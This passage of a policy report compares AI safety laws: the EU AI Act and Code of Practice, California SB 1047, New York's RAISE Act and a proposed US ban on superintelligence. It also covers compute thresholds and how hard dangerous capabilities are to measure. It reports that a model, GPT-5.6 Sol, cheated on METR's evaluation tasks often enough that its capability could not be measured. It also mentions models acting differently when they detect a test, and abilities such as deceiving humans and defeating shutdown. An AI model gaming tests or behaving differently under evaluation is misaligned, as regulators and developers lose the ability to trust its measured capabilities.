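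The state laws don't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. The EU's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered, though it would be under the state laws.

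### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by simulating attacks; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The duty to mitigate applies without any prior incident or test result, so it is closer to a target than to a trigger. However, the Act doesn't state how far a developer must reduce a risk.

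In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives developers a method for choosing that level. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter requires developers to consider four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

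For each of these risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards.

Suppose a developer decides that its current safeguards are adequate for models that score below 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 53%. If experience suggests that better prompting could add ten points, the developer should treat the score as 63% and strengthen the safeguards before release.

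A developer that follows the Code may continue to build, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. The tiers therefore work as capability triggers within a continuing target, much like the combination that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

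The developer must also monitor the model after release. It sends its risk assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must revise the assessment if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, and for its most capable models it generally must send an update at least every six months.

The Code's reporting duties would also cover the theft of model weights, which the US state laws cover only if someone is hurt. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model.

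As in the US states, companies write their own thresholds. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer followed its framework, but the Commission can object to the framework itself, because the binding duty is in Article 55. A developer could therefore follow a lax framework fully and still break the law. This would be hard to prove, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of harm to compare with the developer's choice.

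OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the duties in Article 55, but it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

### What the Commission can inspect, restrict and fine

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching these duties during their first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and ask for access to the source code.

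If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the $1 million maximum for a single violation in California. But if withdrawing a model meant losing €5 billion, the fine would be only 12% of that loss. The power to have a model withdrawn may matter more than the fine, although withdrawing a model does not retrieve weights that the developer has already published.

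The EU divides the burden of proof. A developer has to document why it considers the risk acceptable, but the Commission needs evidence of its own before it can require further safeguards. If tests are inconclusive, a developer that follows the Code should allow for the uncertainty or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Commission could fine it for poor testing, but would struggle to show the substantiated concern needed to require safeguards unless its own evaluators ran better tests.

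### California's duty of reasonable care

California's SB 1047 contained two versions of a target. The first required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes other than training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable such a harm.

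Unlike the duty of care, the ban concerned the model's condition rather than the developer's conduct. A developer that ran every sensible test but missed a dangerous ability might have satisfied the duty of care and still broken the ban.

The bill listed factors for courts to consider when judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of other companies with similar models. The comparison would have helped judges who knew little about AI. It would also have weakened the standard if the whole industry was careless, though none of the factors was conclusive.

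The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, softened it in August 2024. An earlier version had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is more demanding than reasonable care. The amendments also stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties for unsafe practices unless those practices had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for such a change because it preferred to deter companies by holding them responsible for disasters instead of policing their methods beforehand.

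The duty still applied at all times, but its main penalty now applied only after an incident. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice before anyone was hurt. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

Wiener defended the bill as modest, since the largest developers had already promised to test their models and negligence law already required them to take care. OpenAI replied that Congress should regulate the national security risks of AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and discourage them from sharing models openly.

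Li identified a real difficulty with requiring a model to stay safe. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot put them back. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions unless someone else spent at least $10 million on the modification. But cheap modification is one of the main dangers of publishing a powerful model, so exempting it would have left a large gap in the safety requirement.

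In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used it in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a compute threshold and left out the duty of care and the ban.

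### The sentence New York removed

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk. The amended act contains neither provision. A comparison of the two texts shows that the legislature changed much more than the ban:

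| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main safety duty** | Do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk; put safeguards in place | Publish a framework and follow it |
| **Large developer** | Spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Earned more than $500 million in the previous year |
| **Harm that the act addresses** | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
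| **Theft of model weights** | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if it results in death or bodily injury |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban would have mattered most when a developer set its own threshold too high. In the earlier example, a developer whose framework required extra safeguards at a score of 90% could release a model that scored 75% without adding those safeguards. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have argued in court that the release created an unreasonable risk even though the framework allowed it. The state can only check whether the developer followed its own framework under the amended version.

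Opponents focused on the bill's breadth and its effect on business. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that fines in the millions could threaten smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, answered that the bill did not apply to them. He was largely right, since most of the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. A better objection was that the bill never defined "unreasonable", so a developer could not be sure in advance whether a court would find a release illegal.

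Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text. She said the new version built on California's framework and would give the leading technology states a common benchmark. Matching California makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. But California had already dropped its own target, so matching it required New York to drop the ban.

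A proposal in Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, may bring back some form of acceptable level. A summary published by the office of Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and independent verification organisations among the terms the draft defines. A level of mitigation describes how strong the safeguards are, which outsiders may find easier to check than the probability of a disaster.

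### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

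According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind of system.

The sponsors narrowed the first part of the definition in September. Sanders and Casar's initial summary (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would have outlawed a system that was only as good as people at many tasks. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that exceeds people across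 most domains.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, about the same as the EU's threshold. It would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

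Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. It is somewhat unclear how strict this ban is, because the bill's official summary, as Stan describes it, treats a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

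The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

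### Which parts are targets and which are triggers

The bill combines several legal forms, each of which depends on a different measurement:

| Provision | Legal form | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Target that tolerates no such system | Whether the system outperforms people in most domains or could disempower humanity |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Target that tolerates none of the listed abilities | Whether the system has a listed ability |
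| Figure of 10^25 operations | Coverage threshold | How much computing the training uses |
| Pause | Temporary ban with a trigger that ends it | Whether the department has enough staff and clear rules |
| Charter and approval | Target with the burden of proof on the developer | Whether the developer meets rules not yet written |
| Orders to disconnect, modify or disable a system | Trigger for official action | Whether the system is dangerous |

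The pause would make companies stop until an agency was ready to regulate them, whereas the sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend would let them carry on as usual until then. An administration that disliked the law could therefore harm the industry by leaving the department understaffed, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund it. A deadline for the rules, with temporary rules if the department missed it, would reduce this risk.

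The cost of the pause depends largely on its length. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years after the EU's AI Act became law, so two years is a plausible guess for a new American department. If three months without a new model costs a developer $5 billion, two years costs $40 billion. By the formula given earlier, paying $40 billion to avoid a $500 billion loss is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 8%. Sanders and Casar are concerned about human extinction, and for a $50 trillion loss the threshold falls to 0.08%.

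### Applying the definition before a model exists

Only the figure of 10^25 operations is easy to apply before training, because the ban itself depends on abilities that nobody can test until a model is at least partly trained. Developers can often predict how far a model's average error will fall with more training, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear.

A finished model would still be hard to classify. Suppose the department draws up 100 tasks that represent human cognitive work, and a new model beats the average adult at 80 of them and the best specialists at 20. The model exceeds human performance at most tasks if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means a leading specialist. The result would also depend on which tasks the department chose and whether people could use computers for them.

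The second part of the definition avoids the comparison with people but is even harder to test. No one could safely test directly whether a system can overthrow a government, so testers would have to examine component abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and copying itself, and estimate whether the combination was sufficient. As with other bans on what a system could do, prosecutors could act before a catastrophe but would struggle to prove the ability in court.

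The recklessness requirement partly solves the problem of timing. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a company's own forecast gave a planned model a 30% chance of exceeding people in most domains, and its chief executive ordered the training anyway. If the model turned out to be superintelligent, a prosecutor could use the forecast as evidence of recklessness. But the same rule would give executives a reason not to commission forecasts, unless the department required them.

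Officials could rely on the approval process more easily than on the definition. The department could refuse a company's plan because of its forecasts, or require the company to pause partway through training and test the model. It would in effect apply its own rules to the plan, and the definition would matter mainly as an outer limit. The approval process would not cover a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations and became dangerous through later improvements, because its developer would not have had to submit a plan.

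Some of the listed precursors already exist, so they pose the opposite problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors do state in their press release that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Their bill would therefore probably affect existing systems if it banned every listed precursor outright. The objection is weaker against the ban on superintelligence itself, especially now that the sponsors have dropped the word "match".

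The definition also matters because people could go to prison for misapplying it. The Supreme Court's vagueness cases suggest that judges would examine a term such as "most domains" more strictly in a criminal law than in one that only imposed fines. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a regulator can measure plutonium by weight, and performance across "most domains" is harder to measure. Requiring recklessness would make the criminal penalties easier to defend, as would letting the department publish an approved list of tests.

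### Arguments over the ban

Supporters argue that developers have admitted the danger and will not stop by themselves. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited statements by major AI companies that they would pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Some AI company employees agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

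Their statements are evidence that people inside the companies worry about superintelligence, but not that this definition would work. Some groups that share the concern want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

President Trump opposes both the bill's aim and its method. The day before the bill's introduction, he promised in a speech to the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass with Republicans in control of Congress.

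The most common practical objection to a pause is that China would continue while American companies stopped. If Chinese developers would build an equally dangerous system anyway, and the two-year pause therefore prevented only half of the expected loss, it would be worth its cost only if the chance of a $500 billion disaster were above 16%, rather than 8%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that American companies could lose their lead.

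Sanders answers that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear treaties despite their rivalry. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, and a treaty would need a definition that inspectors from both countries could apply. Training compute comes closest to meeting that need among the bill's measures, because inspectors could check data centres and their records without first agreeing on what counts as superhuman.

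## Can regulators tell when a threshold has been crossed?

Regulators can find out roughly how much computing went into a model, but they mostly have to rely on the developer's own figures. Dangerous abilities are harder to measure. In June 2026, a test of one model gave results that differed 24-fold depending on how the testers scored cheating. Even an accurate test may come too late if AI systems keep improving while officials prepare a response.

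### How developers count training compute

The EU's AI Act and the US state laws use the total number of operations in training as a coverage threshold. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate that total. A developer can multiply the model's parameters by its training tokens and by six, as in the earlier example, or it can start from the hardware:

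*C = N × L × H × U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's maximum speed, and *U* the share of that speed it achieves on average. A developer running 10,000 chips at 40% of a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the US states' threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

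The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends requiring two estimates of the total so that officials can compare them. But estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and the study treats only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. The comparison would expose a gross understatement, but not a developer that deliberately understated its total by 40% to stay below the threshold.

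The total also depends on which computing counts. The Commission's main choices are:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and simulated attacks |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material made by a model) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model whose answers the new one learns from |
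| Discarded synthetic examples, if the developer kept others from the same batch | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Even an inspector with full access to the chips could count a different number of operations than an honest developer reports. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and the Commission leaves these repeats out of the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations that took 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips.

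The US state laws count later training as well as the first run but have no comparable list. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computing should count twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and what should happen if models keep learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not another.

### What the total leaves out

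A developer can make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 to generate its answers and train a small model on them. The small model stays under the EU's threshold even if it inherits most of the large one's skill at finding software flaws. The Commission could still designate it as posing a systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

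Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing a model uses to answer a request. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and can check whether its answer works. If the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving the problem within 20 attempts and a more than 99% chance within 100, with no change in its training compute. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the developer uses enough computing for inference.

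More efficient training methods weaken the threshold gradually. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Developers could then build models as capable as today's largest without coming under the US state laws.

More models cross a fixed threshold as companies buy more chips. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

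Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, reviewing it twice a year and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of their options is to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the list short, but a model could drop off because a rival had trained a larger one. A legislature that wants officials to study the newest models should raise the threshold as training runs grow, whereas one that wants to control a particular ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient.

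### Whether anyone can check a developer's report

Rules in the EU, the UK and the United States have relied on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on those figures in any of the three.

The most practical check would be for an agency to compare the developer's report with the cloud company's billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The records are less useful if the developer owns its data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. Erben and colleagues add that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help.

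Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, most flags can be wrong, because large training runs are rare. If an agency screens 1,000 computing jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind, it will flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. Electricity use is a cruder signal, since training a model can draw as much power as simulating the climate.

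Chips could eventually be built to help count the operations used to produce a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an extra processor that would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up all the operations behind the finished model. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and that widespread adoption would take another four years. A law that depended on it would probably not work before the early 2030s.

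A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them could see the whole run. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. But developers trained one model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet with computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). To make evasion harder, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that owners register any cluster above a set speed or amount of memory, and that governments track chips and encourage whistleblowers.

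These gaps are more serious for a treaty than for a domestic law. If a large American company reported a false total, its chip invoices and electricity bills could contradict it, and any of its many employees could expose it. A government that hid a training run from foreign inspectors might control all of that evidence.

### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is still the best available way to decide which models officials should examine first. It is known early, and it lets a small company see that it is exempt without paying for an evaluation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If Epoch's projections are right, legislators will have to raise the threshold to keep the burden light.

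The filter's mistakes are tolerable for the process duties that Casper and colleagues defend, but a law also needs a way to cover dangerous models below the threshold, as the EU's does. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that policymakers be able to update the number and replace the measure.

### Covering companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

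Their approach would cover small models from large developers, such as o1-mini. It would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together.

Research spending is a better guide to what a company can build than revenue, which the US state laws use, because a spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet. Legislators and officials can also follow spending more easily than changes in training methods.

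But companies could dispute which spending counts. The sample clause covers work on models meant to reason roughly as well as a typical person or better. A company with a research budget of $1.2 billion could class $300 million of it as work on simpler systems and fall below the limit. The clause would also not cover a small company that cheaply removed the safeguards from a powerful published model. A law could cover any developer that passes either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, with lighter duties for those that pass only one.

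Maldonado proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities. This definition would be closest to what legislators care about. But it would give developers a reason to avoid testing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, and it would require a way to measure capabilities that gives consistent results.

### A measurement that depended on cheating

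METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task a model can handle, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its testers give the model tasks ranging from a few minutes to a day or more and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

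In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR also calculated the horizon in two other ways, and R&D World reported the results:

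| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. If horizons double every four months, the difference between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 18 months of progress.

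None of the three scoring rules is clearly right for a safety law. When a model takes a shortcut, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, although this takes time. A regulator should at least choose the scoring rule before anyone knows the results, because otherwise the developer will argue for whichever rule keeps its model below the threshold.

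METR was also running short of difficult tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Completing three of those five instead of two would raise a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60%. METR's estimate also uses the shorter tasks, but they provide little information about a model that completes nearly all of them.

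Estimates were uncertain even for models well within the limits of what the test could measure. METR had earlier estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A legal threshold of four hours would have fallen inside that range, so neither the developer nor a regulator could have been sure whether the model had crossed it.

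The Decoder reports that METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far above the best existing models. Officials could act on that conclusion only if the law let them rely on expert judgement and not just the number. They would also need results that the developer had not vetted, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

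### Tests of biological and cyber abilities

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial much like the ideal experiment described in the Carnegie Endowment paper, but with harmless laboratory work in place of a weapon. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus.

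In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the chance of success from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. Because this result is inconclusive, a developer could release the model under the invented trigger clause but not under the target clause.

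The trial was also too slow. It used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results appeared in 2026. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would probably take longer, so regulators also need quick question-based tests.

Cyber abilities are easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice network worked. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, but it revised this to a faster rate within months. Suppose the dangerous level is eight times the current one. Officials who assume that ability doubles every eight months would expect models to reach that level in two years, but if it doubles every four months, they have only one year to prepare.

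### How much ability can grow before a safeguard applies

The lead time is the time between a threshold being crossed and a safeguard taking effect. If *t* is the time between tests, *r* the time the legal response takes and *d* the doubling time of the measured ability, then in the worst case the ability grows by a factor of

*G = 2^((t + r) / d)*

If tests are run every six months, a response takes 12 months and the ability doubles every four months, the lead time is 18 months and the ability grows 2^(18/4), or about 23-fold, in that time. If tests are run monthly and a response takes one month, it grows only about 1.4-fold. The table also shows results for a doubling time of eight months, the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate for cyber tasks.

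| Time between tests | Time to respond | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 23-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 1 month | 12 months | 9.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 6 months | 1 month | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

The calculation assumes that a developer crosses the threshold just after a test. If the crossing happens halfway between two tests, the growth in the slowest case is about 13-fold instead of 23-fold. The calculation also assumes that the next test detects the crossing, that ability keeps doubling at a steady rate, and that developers keep releasing better models while officials respond. Most of the growth would come from new models, since an existing model would not become 23 times as capable without improvements. A 23-fold increase in a test result doesn't mean that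 a disaster is 23 times as likely.

In the slowest case, a faster response helps more than frequent testing. Cutting the response from twelve months to one reduces the growth from 23-fold to 3.4-fold, while testing every month reduces it only to 9.5-fold. Twelve months is realistic if a legislature waits for the test result before writing the safeguard. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed it, not counting the time spent negotiating it. A response within a month is plausible only if the law already specifies the safeguard and the developer has prepared it.

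Training compute can give regulators some of the missing time. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers commit their computing resources up to two weeks before training starts, and that training usually takes two to six months. They recommend that developers notify officials before training, when it ends and when the model is final. An agency could then prepare its tests and experts during training.

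### Warning margins and false alarms

A buffer like the one the Carnegie Endowment paper recommends can also allow for the lead time, if it is at least as large as the growth expected before the safeguard applies. Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous. If ability can grow 23-fold during the lead time, the trigger should be set at about 1.8 hours. If ability can grow only 1.4-fold, the trigger can be as high as 28 hours.

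Regulators would need a further margin for measurement error. The top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the 28-hour trigger to about 13 hours and the 1.8-hour trigger to about 50 minutes.

A wide margin also catches models that are not dangerous. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have crossed the 1.8-hour trigger, although its estimated horizon was only a fifteenth of the supposed danger level. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones for two dangers it considered, automating AI research and escaping human control. A developer that had to halt every such model would have a strong reason to fight the law or dispute the test.

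The right margin therefore depends on what the trigger requires. Suppose ten models cross an early trigger and only one would have become dangerous. The nine false alarms cost $45 million if each leads to $5 million of extra testing, but $45 billion if each leads to a three-month halt costing $5 billion. A law could require extra testing at a horizon of two hours and stronger security at 13 hours, but let an official order a halt only when the estimate was close to 40 hours.

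## Can anyone show that a system is in a safe state?

A developer can use its shutdown switch to show that it works. Showing that a model keeps the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 100,000, as the invented target clause requires, is much harder. The developer needs a precise definition of the harm, an accepted level of risk, a model of how the system's behaviour could lead to the harm, and evidence that stays valid as the system changes.

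### From a defined harm to a number

The definition must settle which attacks count as ones an AI model contributed to. An attacker might use a model only to translate an order form for laboratory equipment. If that counts, almost any general-purpose model could breach the target. If only full instructions count, a model that supplied the one step an attacker was missing would comply.

Choosing the acceptable level of risk requires value judgements that testing cannot settle. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The level also depends on how the law treats large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of 100,000 deaths both average 0.1 deaths a year. A limit on the average treats them alike, but a law can set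 a separate limit for each size of disaster, with stricter limits for larger ones.

The next step is to estimate the risk with the earlier formula, *R = N × p × (1 − s)*. A developer might assume one attempt every ten years, a 1 in 100 chance that the model's help turns an attempt into an attack, and safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. The yearly risk is then 1 in 100,000, which just meets the target.

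But each input is a guess. The number of attempts and the share that gets past the safeguards could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and *p* by a factor of ten. If all the errors point the same way, the true risk could be as low as 1 in 9 million or as high as 1 in 1,100. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the plausible range would still be about 1 in 1.6 million to 1 in 6,000. A regulator could not tell from this estimate whether the developer had complied.

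The estimate of *p* may well be off by a factor of ten. The 2026 trial with 153 novices did not establish whether AI helped them with laboratory work, and the step from laboratory work to an attack adds more uncertainty.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what society cares about. If a company sets a risk threshold in advance, it has less room to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how much money a release would make. A risk threshold also lets the company compare spending on different dangers and replace an old safeguard with a better one, since it specifies the result rather than the method.

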